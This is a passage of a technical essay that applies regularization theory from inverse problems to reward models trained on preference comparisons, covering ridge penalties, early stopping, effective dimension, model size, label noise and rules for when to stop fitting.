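No other λ would do better in this example. When the true weights favour no direction, Ali and colleagues give the best λ as the noise variance of one measurement divided by n, over the average squared true weight, which here is 0.01/1. Ridge with this λ also gives the Bayesian posterior mean if the noise is Gaussian and the prior treats the weights as independent Gaussian draws around zero with that average square. More generally, a penalty is minus the logarithm of a prior, up to a constant, and minimizing misfit plus penalty finds the most probable solution. For the average Bradley-Terry loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖²,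 a Gaussian prior of variance τ² corresponds to λ = 1/(nτ²), so the same prior has less influence as the number of comparisons n grows.

Ridge does worse than early-stopped gradient descent when the true reward lies mostly in the well-determined directions. At s = 0.1, ridge leaves out 9% of the solution, while gradient descent leaves out 0.003%. Lowering λ would reduce that bias but let in more noise from the weak directions. If the true weights are 1 in the two strongest directions and 0 in the other two, the best ridge fit (λ ≈ 0.04) has an error of 0.19, while the best early-stopped fit (17 steps) has an error of 0.13.

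The disadvantage can grow with more data because, once the target is smoother than a certain level, the error of ridge stops improving at the best possible rate. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves that this effect, called *saturation*, occurs in kernel ridge regression, and reports that researchers first observed it in linear inverse problems. *Sharp convergence rates for Spectral methods via the feature space decomposition method* (2025) attributes it to the part of the solution that ridge leaves out, which decays too slowly as s grows.

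In *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure this decay by a filter's *qualification*, the largest power of λ/s that bounds the omitted fraction. Qualification is 1 for ridge and unlimited for gradient descent. Applying ridge q times, each time to the previous fit's residual, raises its qualification to q. In the row for s = 0.1, a second application cuts the omitted fraction from 9% to 0.8%.

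Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, for well-specified linear regression, early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while even optimally tuned ridge can be worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. But *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds a high-dimensional linear setting where the best explicit penalty is nearly efficient and the best early stopping is not. The results are compatible because the first holds only up to a constant factor. For a reward model, nobody knows in advance how the true reward is spread over the directions, and getting the regularization strength roughly right probably matters more than the choice between the two methods.

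Developers can also combine a penalty with early stopping. In a simulation with 40 observations and 100 parameters, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that using a weaker penalty than the best one and stopping at the right time does about as well as training to convergence with the best penalty. Stopping early helps little if the penalty is already too strong.

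Weak regularization is sometimes harmless. Lu and colleagues study noisy squared-error regression on a high-dimensional sphere, with the sample size growing as a power of the dimension. If the target is rough enough, the prediction error keeps the best possible order even as λ falls to zero and the fit reproduces every noisy label. For smoother targets, the error exceeds the best possible order by a power of the dimension. The result concerns average error, so it gives little assurance about errors on the high-scoring responses that a policy is trained to produce.

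### When judges choose instead of measuring

Real judges report which response they prefer but not by how much, so developers fit the reward with the logistic loss. The eigenvalues then come from the earlier matrix H, divided by the number of pairs. Each pair's weight in H, p(1 − p), depends on the reward being estimated. The weight is 0.25 for every pair when training starts from zero rewards, and it falls to 0.018 for a pair whose rewards differ by 4. A direction can therefore be well determined early in training and poorly determined later, after the rewards have spread out. The filters describe small changes around a given fit, and no single filter describes the whole training path.

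Penalizing and early stopping also give somewhat different results. Suppose one response has won all its comparisons with another, so that the best-fitting gap between their rewards is infinite. Ridge with λ = 0.01 gives a gap of 3.4, and 100 gradient steps with η = 1 give 4.6. Dividing λ by ten or taking ten times as many steps raises these only to 5.2 and 6.9, respectively, because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Wu and colleagues note that a looser correspondence between the two methods holds for every smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss.

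The form of the implied penalty depends on the optimizer. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects gradient descent to a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and mirror descent, which measures distance between weights differently, to other penalties. Developers commonly train reward models with variants of Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, so their early stopping may not be equivalent to plain ridge.

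### Regularizers for reward models

The regularizers that developers apply to reward models differ in which directions they shrink and in what they shrink them towards.

Weight decay is ridge regularization on the network's weights, equivalent to a Gaussian prior. With frozen features and plain gradient steps, it shrinks the weights along directions in which compared pairs seldom differ, which moves the model towards giving all responses equal rewards. If the developer instead trains a small add-on to fixed pretrained weights, decay on the add-on pulls the model towards the pretrained network.

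A Gaussian prior can also apply directly to the scores of individual items, as in the classical Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier chain of ten items, with 100 near-even comparisons per link, a prior of variance 1 keeps 99% of the sharpest zigzag between neighbours but only 71% of the slow drift from one end to the other. The prior also sets the undetermined constant to zero.

For a pair with scores r_w and r_l, the reward-size penalty r_w² + r_l² equals half the sum of (r_w + r_l)² and (r_w − r_l)². The prompt's free constant appears only in r_w + r_l, so penalizing only (r_w + r_l)² centres the scores around zero without shrinking the gap between them.

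*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes a penalty on the value that the best policy could attain under the fitted reward. When the data are fixed, the method penalizes high attainable value, which favors pessimistic rewards. When the method can collect new comparisons, it reverses the term's sign, which favors optimistic rewards and so encourages exploration. The method also has to fix the average reward under some reference distribution, because the penalty depends on the constant that the fit leaves undetermined.

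**Bounded rewards.** If the final layer can output only values between −2 and 2, no gap exceeds 4 and no predicted probability exceeds 98.2%. This shrinks large gaps to the limit but can leave small ones unchanged. The bound also caps the earlier amplification factor for errors in the win probability at about 57. However, excellent and good responses may get almost the same score.

**Label smoothing.** The developer replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε, which makes the best reward gap for a pair ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. This is Burger's data smoothing, since it moves the labels to where the inverse is finite. But it doesn't filter by eigenvalue. When rewards are nearly equal, it multiplies every direction by 1 − 2ε, so the poorly determined directions stay just as noisy in relative terms, and it has no effect in the null space.

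Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, get much the same effect by putting a prior on the preference probability itself. With a uniform prior and penalty weight λ, their loss for one pair is lowest at a probability of (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), which is 92% for λ = 0.1 and 67% for λ = 1. The ordinary loss would push this probability to 100%.

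**Information bottleneck.** *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has the network turn each response into a random code, from which a second, small network computes the reward. The loss also penalizes the distance between each response's code distribution and the same standard Gaussian. A feature therefore enters the code only if it reduces the preference-prediction error by more than it increases the penalty, and a strong enough penalty gives all responses the same code distribution. This is meant to discard features that are irrelevant to preference, such as length, but the bottleneck will tend to keep length if it predicts the labels in the training data.

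In the experiments, GPT-4 compared Llama2-7B policies trained with the bottleneck model against ones trained with a standard reward model. On helpfulness prompts, the bottleneck version won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. The results were less clear against a standard reward model combined with the usual KL penalty on the policy. On harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck version, without that penalty, won 34.9% and lost 28.4% with Llama2-7B, but won 29.7% and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B.

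**A pretrained starting point.** Gradient descent from a starting point θ₀ applies its filter to the distance from θ₀, so it shrinks the solution towards θ₀ instead of zero. With frozen features, every step is a combination of the observed differences z, so the null-space component of θ₀ doesn't change. This also applies to a randomly initialized final layer. Hong and colleagues draw its weights with variance 1/(d + 1) for d features. If the features have size around 1, the untrained scores have a standard deviation of about 1, and without weight decay the null-space component of the random weights remains after training.

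Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much a pretrained network contributes to a reward model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings, then scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma models favored words about relationships. On a dataset of 77,000 preferences, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset. Two existing models trained with an extra regularizer, which preserved the network's ability to generate text, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though that comparison does not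 isolate the regularizer's effect.

### What fills the null space

In the earlier dataset, where the longer answer is always more polite, suppose the longer answer has one more unit of each feature than the shorter one, and the comparisons establish that the two weights add up to 2. The following fits all predict the observed labels equally well, but they give very different scores to a long, rude answer (+1 for length, −1 for politeness).

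| How we choose among the fits | Weight on length | Weight on politeness | Score of a long, rude answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest weights, politeness recorded in units a tenth the size | 0.02 | 1.98 | −1.96 |
| Gradient descent from pretrained weights (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 4 |

(The second row gives the weights in the original units.) More comparisons of the same kind would not change these scores, because the regularizer alone determines them. In this example, even the units of measurement matter. Whether a long, rude answer deserves a high score is a question about values, so choosing a regularizer for this dataset means taking a position on that question. Burger observes that in inverse problems the choice among equally good solutions is often hidden or imprecise.

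Weakly determined directions raise the same issue in a milder form. In the last row of the filter table, ridge gives the exact solution a weight of 9% and zero a weight of 91%. Some of the null space, however, has no moral content. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so the constant can be chosen for convenience.

Every estimator implies a claim of this kind, even if the claim is never stated. Gradient descent from zero with no penalty still returns the smallest weights in the null space, which amounts to assuming that features the comparisons never separated deserve equal credit per unit. Starting from a pretrained model without instruction tuning isn't neutral either. Hong and colleagues use such models to avoid biased preferences, but Christian and colleagues found the difference between Llama and Gemma in the pretrained versions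 as well. They conclude that choosing a base model is a choice of values as much as of performance.

Some regularizers still make better claims about the reward than others. A developer can score a few long, rude answers before and after training to see what the regularizer implies, then change it or collect comparisons that separate length from rudeness. Reporting the whole range of rewards that fit the data would avoid picking one, but keeping that range finite in a null direction requires a limit on how large a reward may be, which is another regularizer.

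## How large a reward model should be

A developer with 100,000 comparisons can fit a reward model with one billion parameters or seventy billion. We can't use regularization theory to choose between them without assuming something about the true reward.

### What a guarantee has to assume

For any estimation method, there is a truth for which the error shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. Blanchard and Mücke treat this as well established, and Abhishake, Bubba and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inverse learning and ℓ¹-regularization*, connect it with the No Free Lunch theorem. Any guaranteed rate of convergence therefore excludes some truths in advance.

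The usual way to exclude them is a *source condition*. Each direction of weight space from the earlier filters has an eigenvalue s. A source condition of order r requires the true weight in each direction to be s^r times some number h, with the squares of these numbers adding up to at most R². If r is 0, this only limits the overall size of the weights. If r is ½ and R is 1, the weight can be at most 0.1 in a direction with s = 0.01, and at most 0.01 in one with s = 0.0001. The larger r is, the more the true weights must be concentrated in directions that the data determine well.

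For a reward, this means that a property on which compared answers seldom differ must also matter little to the judges. That seems reasonable for many matters of style but doubtful for rare and serious harms. Few pairs in an ordinary dataset differ in whether an answer helps someone make a weapon, but the true reward should put a large weight on that difference.

The rate also depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Blanchard and Mücke prove for linear problems with squared error that if the k-th largest eigenvalue falls as 1/k^b, the best possible reconstruction error shrinks as n^(−br/(2br+b+1)) and the best possible prediction error as n^(−b(r+½)/(2br+b+1)). The exponents of 0.2 and 0.4 in the earlier example come from b = 2 and r = ½. Other values of r, with b still at 2, give the following.

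| r | Data needed to halve the prediction error | Data needed to halve the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 times as much | 131,000 times as much |
| 0.5 | 6 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 11 times as much |

Reconstruction depends almost entirely on the source condition, which has little effect on prediction. A developer who sees held-out accuracy improve as the dataset grows therefore learns very little about r, which determines whether the learned reward is also getting closer to the true one.

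These theorems assume that judges report reward gaps with noise. *Beyond Least-Squares* (Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues, 2019) adapts both assumptions to a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, so the approach carries over to a reward model with frozen features. Abhishake and colleagues allow a nonlinear forward map and penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which suits cases where the truth depends on only a few features. They also list earlier work showing that ridge with a nonlinear forward map reaches the same rates as in the linear case. The Bradley-Terry map is also nonlinear, but those results use squared error, not the likelihood that developers maximize.

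### Counting the directions a fit uses

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how much freedom a regularized fit has. A better one is the *effective dimension*, the sum of the ridge filter's factors over all directions:

N(λ) = Σ s/(s + λ).

A direction adds nearly one to N(λ) when s is far above λ and nearly zero when s is far below it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes N(λ) as the number of "active" directions at a given λ. In the earlier table with four directions, ridge with λ = 0.01 uses 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09, or about 2.5 directions.

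For a larger example, suppose a model has 4,096 features whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k². The effective dimension is 15 with λ = 0.01 and 154 with λ = 0.0001, so weakening the penalty a hundredfold makes the fit about ten times as flexible. If we double the number of features to 8,192 and continue the same spectrum, the effective dimensions become 15 and 155. The extra 4,096 parameters raise the effective dimension by about one at the weaker penalty and by practically nothing at the stronger one.

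The effective dimension N(λ) matters because, in ridge regression, noise adds at most N(λ)/n times its variance to the average squared prediction error. Without a penalty, the factor is the total number of features divided by n. For the logistic loss, the eigenvalues are those of the matrix H divided by the number of pairs, as before. A network trained end to end has no fixed spectrum, so the effective dimension describes it at most near a given fit.

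### Size as a regularizer

Choosing a small model is a way to regularize. It restricts the fit to a limited set of rewards, such as all combinations of m chosen directions, so components outside that set can't be amplified. In inverse problems this is called regularization by projection, and solving on a coarser grid is an example. Increasing m weakens the regularization, as decreasing λ does. The model needs an m large enough to represent the true reward but small enough to limit the noise in the estimate.

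The best number of directions to fit, m, grows slowly with the number of comparisons, n. This example keeps the eigenvalues at 1/k² and assumes a source condition with r = ½ and R = 1 and a noise variance of 1. If the fit uses the m strongest directions, noise contributes m/n to the squared prediction error, and the omitted directions contribute at most 1/(m + 1)⁴. The sum is smallest at m = 4 for 1,000 comparisons, m = 12 for 100,000 and m = 32 for ten million. Each hundredfold increase in data multiplies the best m by roughly 2.5 to 3.

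With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 available features, the options compare as follows.

| Fit | Worst-case squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 features, no penalty | 0.041 |
| The 12 strongest directions, no penalty | 0.00016 |
| All 4,096 features, ridge with λ = 0.005 | 0.00013 |

Without a penalty, the large model is about 260 times worse than the small one. With a suitable penalty, it is slightly better than the small one and has an effective dimension of 22. So in this example, the theory gives no reason to avoid using 4,096 features, as long as the penalty is suitable.

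A small language model may also be the wrong way to project. Truncation keeps the strongest directions of a large feature set, whereas a smaller network learns its own features in pretraining, and these may represent what the judges care about less well. Suppose the true reward includes a weight on whether a proof is correct. Ridge with λ = 0.005 recovers 96% of that weight if correctness is the third strongest direction, but only 0.2% if it is the 300th. That rank depends on the network, so changing the network's size can change the source condition as well as the number of parameters.

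### A theorem for deep reward models

Most of this theory concerns fixed features. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks that learn their own features from comparisons. Every prompt has the same finite list of possible responses, and d numbers between 0 and 1 describe the input. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or another of a similar kind. The theorem also assumes that:

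- the true reward is bounded and has smoothness β (for β = 2, roughly, bounded second derivatives)
- the comparisons connect all the responses, in the sense that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian stays above a fixed constant
- training finds the network with the highest likelihood of all.

Smoothness is the counterpart of the source condition here. Luo and colleagues measure error by *regret*, the average true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest fitted score.

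They then add a condition on how clear the judges' preferences are. A prompt is a near-tie if the best response beats a rival with a probability within t of 50%, and the share of near-ties must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). The condition has no effect when α = 0. When α = ½, halving t halves the permitted share, and as α approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

The proof splits the error into two parts, much as the projection example does. A larger network approximates the true reward more closely, but the bound on the sampling error rises with the number of parameters. Luo and colleagues balance the two with a width that depends on d and β and not on the amount of data, and with a depth that grows as N^(d/(2d+4β)), up to a logarithm, for N comparisons. That is close to √N when d is much larger than β. They prefer depth because the number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but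 with the square of width. With this network, and again up to logarithms, regret shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

For β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent approaches 1/7 under the strongest margin condition, and halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data. Without a margin condition, the exponent is 1/21, and halving the bound takes about two million (2²¹) times as much data.

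The second figure is more pessimistic than necessary. If the fitted model prefers the wrong response, the true reward lost can't exceed the sum of the model's errors on the two responses. Regret is therefore at most √2 times the root-mean-square error of the reward, whatever the margin. Combined with the paper's own bound on that error, this gives an exponent of 1/14, so halving the bound on regret takes 16,384 times as much data.

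*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a better bound on the error for a related model, using a network of the same shape. The error itself falls at the rate that the 2025 paper proved for the squared error, and no method can improve on that rate over the same class of functions, except by logarithmic factors. If the rate carries over to the 2025 setting, halving the regret bound takes about 11 times as much data with the strongest margin and 128 times as much without a margin.

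These numbers reflect the state of the proofs more than the behaviour of any particular reward model. They are upper bounds for the least favourable reward of a given smoothness, and a real reward may be much easier to learn. They also depend heavily on d. If we set d to the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and keep β = 2, guaranteeing half the regret under the 2025 bound takes 2^2,050 times as much data, even with the best margin. Reward models nevertheless work, which suggests that the rewards people fit depend on far fewer directions than the input has, or that pretraining has already found the useful ones.

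The network in the theorem is impractical to build. For β = 2, d = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give a width of about a million and a depth of about 100,000 layers, or about 10¹⁷ parameters. The constants were chosen to make the proof work. The 2026 paper also notes that its bounds apply to the global maximum of the likelihood, which gradient-based training may never reach.

An upper bound on the error can rise with size even when the error itself doesn't, so we need experiments to show whether it does. Luo and colleagues ran one on an artificial problem with ten input dimensions, two responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13, which took the number of parameters from 64 to about 20 million. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose. But it was close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes, so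 the exact size mattered little.

### Reward models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

In the largest experiment on real preferences, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes counted as the better one. All three models trained for a single epoch with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same learning rate and batch size. *WorldPM* measured their loss on other people's test sets throughout training.

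On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or is well written but off the point, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, size made a large difference. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six test sets, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six. On subjective tests, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more data didn't help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

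Style explains part of the subjective result. Wang and colleagues found that the models at first relied on length even more than the voters did. Early in training, the model they examined was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs where voters preferred the shorter one. Only the second figure rose much afterwards. We would expect this from a spectral filter if length is a strongly determined direction, though nobody measured the spectrum. Larger models and longer training reduced the reliance on length, but some of the subjective tests reward it. Once the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the subjective tests too, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it did slightly worse.

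The objective results look like approximation error. A model that can't tell a correct proof from an incorrect one can't learn to reward correctness, however many comparisons it sees. But a 72B model also differs from a 1.5B model in what it learned before it saw any comparisons, and the experiment doesn't separate that difference from the effect of size.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether a larger model does worse when data are scarce. They trained the original 7B and 72B models, without the StackExchange stage, on HelpSteer2, which has only about 7,000 human comparisons. The 72B model had about ten million parameters per comparison, yet it was more accurate than the 7B model on 14 of 18 reward-model tests, tied on one and less accurate on three. The researchers trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which is a form of early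 stopping.

Other work mostly agrees:

- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same set of roughly 21,800 pairs of stories. These judges name the better of two stories instead of scoring each one, so they aren't Bradley-Terry models. A fixed 32B evaluator supplied the labels and later rated the 4B policies trained with each judge. With judges that answer directly, the policy's best Elo rating was 1,488 for a 4B judge, 1,549 for 8B and 1,719 for 14B. With judges that reason first, 8B did slightly better than 14B.
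- Within the scaling law of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who follow an experimental design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters all show the same form of dependence on the amount of data.
- *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, provided that data are sufficient.
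- *CodeScaler* (2026) gives scores of 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on the benchmark RM-Bench for reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest still beat an older 7B reward model for code, which scored 72.2.

The last comparison shows that size is only one of the things that matter. The same is true of the amount of data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that pooling nearly all the popular open preference datasets gave worse results than using a curated mixture. The n in the formulas counts informative comparisons, so adding poor ones doesn't justify a larger model.

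At the sizes developers actually use, the evidence gives little support to the idea that a reward model should be small because comparisons are few. This evidence is weakened by its frequent use of learned evaluators and benchmarks in place of human judges. Raychev and colleagues say explicitly that their ratings do not establish better writing by human standards.

### Can extra parameters absorb the noise?

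Some researchers would go further and say that large models don't need regularization at all. A network with enough parameters can fit every noisy label exactly and still predict well on new cases, which is called *benign overfitting*. In a related phenomenon, *double descent*, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the data, and then falls again.

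A linear example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a linear model is fitted to 1,000 measurements with a noise variance of 1, using independent Gaussian features of equal strength and the smallest weights that fit best. By a standard formula, noise adds 1 to the squared prediction error with 500 features, 110 with 990, 1 with 2,000 and 0.11 with 10,000. Near the peak, the data barely determine some directions, and the fit divides by their tiny eigenvalues, which amplifies the noise. Far beyond the peak, many sets of weights reproduce the labels, and the smallest weights spread the noise thinly. They also spread the true signal thinly, so with 10,000 equally important features the fit misses 90% of it.

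Overfitting is benign when the truth lies in a few strong directions and there are very many weak ones to absorb the noise. Suppose there are ten directions with eigenvalue 1 and a million with eigenvalue 0.0001, and again 1,000 measurements. The smallest weights that reproduce every noisy label then treat the ten strong directions almost exactly as ridge regression would with λ = 0.1, which is the sum of the weak eigenvalues, 100, divided by 1,000. Noise adds only about 1% of its variance to the average squared prediction error. The model has a million and ten parameters, but it effectively uses about nine directions to predict, and the rest act as a penalty that is not written in the training objective. Benign overfitting is a form of regularization, so it is not evidence that large models can do without regularization.

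This hidden penalty has a drawback for reward models in particular, because optimization favours responses that the model overrates. In the example, the noise stored in the weak directions shifts a typical predicted gap by 0.03 noise standard deviations. If a pair's weak features had the same total size but lined up with the stored noise, the shift would be about 32 standard deviations. A randomly drawn pair will almost never line up like this, but some of the responses favoured by optimization may lie in that direction.

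Label noise does seem to harm real reward models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, are noisy, and says that reward models tend to memorize such errors. The measured harm depends on whether one tests the reward model itself or a policy trained against it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained for five epochs with half its labels randomized still scored 0.757 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 0.843 with the original labels. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained against a 3B reward model had a win rate of 74.3% when the reward model's labels were clean and 48.7% when 30% of them were flipped. With the flipped labels, the policy's quality also declined late in training.

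A larger model doesn't solve this problem by itself. *CleanRM* (2026) corrects for noisy feedback using a small clean sample, and tests this on models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Across these sizes, the correction reduced mean squared error by 32% to 41% compared with training on the uncorrected feedback. The gain would have been much smaller if the largest models had fit the noise without harm. The linear example also doesn't carry over directly, because a logistic fit that ranks every comparison correctly has no finite optimal weights.

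### Smaller, or large but regularized?

In the linear theory, a reward model should be large but regularized. Its effective dimension should match the data and the noise, and the penalty or the stopping time can set that dimension at any number of parameters. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves a precise version of this for linear regression on projected features. Under its assumptions, a larger model is never worse than a smaller one if the ridge penalty is tuned optimally at each size, so the double descent peak disappears.

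The proof relies on the optimal penalty, which a developer has to estimate. The fair way to compare sizes is therefore to tune the regularization separately for each and compare the best results. Using one setting for all sizes, as WorldPM did with its learning rate, can make a size look worse than it is. For frozen features, a developer can also compute N(λ) from the eigenvalues of H. If N(λ) is in the thousands and there are only a few thousand comparisons, the penalty is too weak, whether the network has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion.

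This advice is an extrapolation for networks trained end to end. The experiments are consistent with it, especially the one with 7,000 comparisons and 72 billion parameters, but they support it for benchmark accuracy and provide much less evidence about the highest-scoring responses.

The case for a smaller model is stronger there. A model that can't represent a direction can't store noise in it, so a policy can't exploit noise there. But the model's scores also omit anything in that direction that people care about. A small model is safer if the omitted direction is trivial, such as the exact choice of punctuation. But if the omitted direction is whether the code in an answer works, a small model will give high scores to code that looks right but fails. Held-out comparisons from the usual source can't show which case applies, so a developer would have to collect pairs that differ mainly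 in the omitted direction.

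## Rules for when to stop fitting

A large reward model performs well only with a suitable penalty or, under gradient descent, a suitable number of steps. Inverse-problem theory has several rules for choosing these, which differ mainly in the information they require besides the data.

| Rule | Needs besides the data | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| A priori | noise level, smoothness of the truth | the λ given by a formula |
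| Discrepancy principle | noise level | the first fit whose misfit is down to the noise |
| Balancing (Lepskii) | noise level | the strongest regularization whose fit agrees with all weaker ones, within the noise |
| L-curve | nothing | the corner in a plot of misfit against solution size |
| Generalized cross-validation | nothing | the smallest misfit after a correction for flexibility |

An a priori rule fixes λ before anyone looks at the data. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) analyse one in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*. For a source condition of order r and size R, it amounts to λ = (δ/R)^(2/(2r+1)), up to a constant factor. If δ is 0.01 and R is 1, the rule gives about 2,150 gradient steps of size 1 for r = 0.1, 100 steps for r = ½ and 22 steps for r = 1. The formula is of little practical use because nobody knows r for a real reward.

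The balancing rule does not need r. It starts from the weakest regularization and strengthens it as long as the new fit differs from every weaker one by no more than a fixed multiple of the weaker fit's noise. A larger difference means that the penalty has begun to remove signal. *Lepskii Principle in Supervised Learning* (2019) bounds the noise in the weights of a kernel fit by roughly σ√(N(λ)/(λn)), where σ² is the noise variance and N(λ) the effective dimension. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1/k², 100,000 measurements and σ = 1, this bound is 0.12 at λ = 0.01 and 3.9 at λ = 0.0001. With a multiple of four, the rule rejects any stronger penalty that moves the weights by more than about 0.5 from the fit at λ = 0.01. Comparing against the fit at λ = 0.0001 rules out very little because its noise bound is so much larger.

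Mücke (2018), in *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle*, proves that a version of this rule reaches the best possible rate up to a factor of log log n, without holding back any data. Balancing the prediction error, which is the easiest to work with, also balances the reconstruction error. The drawback is computation, since the rule needs all the candidate fits up to some limit and then compares them pair by pair, as Celisse and Wahl (2020) point out in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*. For a reward model, the candidates could be saved checkpoints from one training run, but trying different penalties requires a new run for each.

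Two common rules use only the data. Per Christian Hansen's L-curve plots the size of the weights against the misfit on logarithmic scales, with one point per λ. As λ falls, the misfit at first drops quickly while the weights hardly grow. Later the weights grow quickly while the misfit hardly drops. The rule picks the λ at the corner between these two stretches. Grace Wahba's generalized cross-validation divides the average squared misfit by (1 − N(λ)/n)² and picks the λ with the smallest result. With n = 1,000 measurements, a fit that uses N(λ) = 100 directions and has an average squared misfit of 0.9 scores 1.11. A fit that uses 500 directions and has an average squared misfit of 0.4 scores 1.6, so the rule picks the first fit even though the second is closer to the data.

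### Stopping at the noise

The discrepancy principle goes back to David Phillips and Vladimir Morozov in the 1960s. In the linear problem Aθ = g with noisy data g, it stops at the first step t for which

‖Aθ_t − g‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a constant slightly above 1.

The reason is that even the true weights don't fit the data exactly. Their misfit is the noise, which has size δ. A fit with a smaller misfit is matching errors in the data, and the data can't justify preferring it.

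Fitting further also requires large changes to the weights, because the remaining misfit is mostly in the weak directions. Where s = 0.0001, removing a misfit of 0.01 moves the weight by one unit. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, describe the principle as finding the iteration at which the algorithm starts to fit the noise.

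### The Bakushinskii veto

In 1984 Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that, under worst-case noise, no method for an unstable problem can be guaranteed to converge without using δ. This is inconvenient, since few people know how large their errors are. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* (Becker, 2018) gives the exact statement. Call a method convergent if, for any exact data, its largest error over all data sets within δ of the exact data goes to zero as δ does. A convergent method that chooses λ from the data alone exists if and only if the inverse is continuous, so none exists for an unstable problem.

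If such a method exists, it must return the true solution when given exact data, because exact data count as noisy data for every noise level δ. Suppose a sequence of exact data sets approaches another exact data set y. Each is also a noisy version of y, and the noise shrinks to zero, so the method's answers must approach the solution for y. But those answers are the data sets' own true solutions, so the inverse must already be continuous.

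In the deblurring example, a blurred photograph may contain a faint pattern of 19.9 cycles. Either the original picture contained the same pattern at 199 times the contrast, or the camera added it as noise. The photograph is the same in both cases, so we can judge which is more plausible only if we know how much noise the camera makes.

The veto concerns worst-case behavior in a limit, so data-only rules can still work well on a given problem. Becker notes that they can give remarkably good results. The veto also doesn't strictly apply to a linear problem with finitely many features, which is at worst ill-conditioned.

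### How random noise gets around it

Worst-case noise can look exactly like a signal, but random noise usually can't. Becker's main theorem shows that the veto depends on which noise distributions we allow. It still holds if the noise may have any distribution with mean zero and bounded covariance, because some of those distributions can mimic worst-case noise. For some particular distributions, such as Gaussian white noise, data-only methods converge. Becker constructs one for exact data that vary smoothly from one measurement point to the next. Differences between neighbouring measurements are then almost pure noise, so the method can estimate the noise level from them and use a balancing rule to choose when to stop.

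Harrach and colleagues assume less about the noise but require repeated measurements. They average n independent measurements of the same quantity, estimate the noise level of the average from the scatter between the measurements, and use this estimate in the discrepancy principle. The solution then converges in probability to the true one for any noise distribution with finite variance, at almost the same rate as if the noise level were known.

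Convergence in probability still allows rare but very large errors. In a counterexample from the same paper, the measurements underestimate the noise with a probability of at least 1 in 10ⁿ, and the squared error in those cases grows like 100ⁿ, so the average squared error goes to infinity. The remedy is an *emergency stop*, which keeps λ at or above 1/n. With it, the average squared error also goes to zero if the noise has a finite fourth moment.

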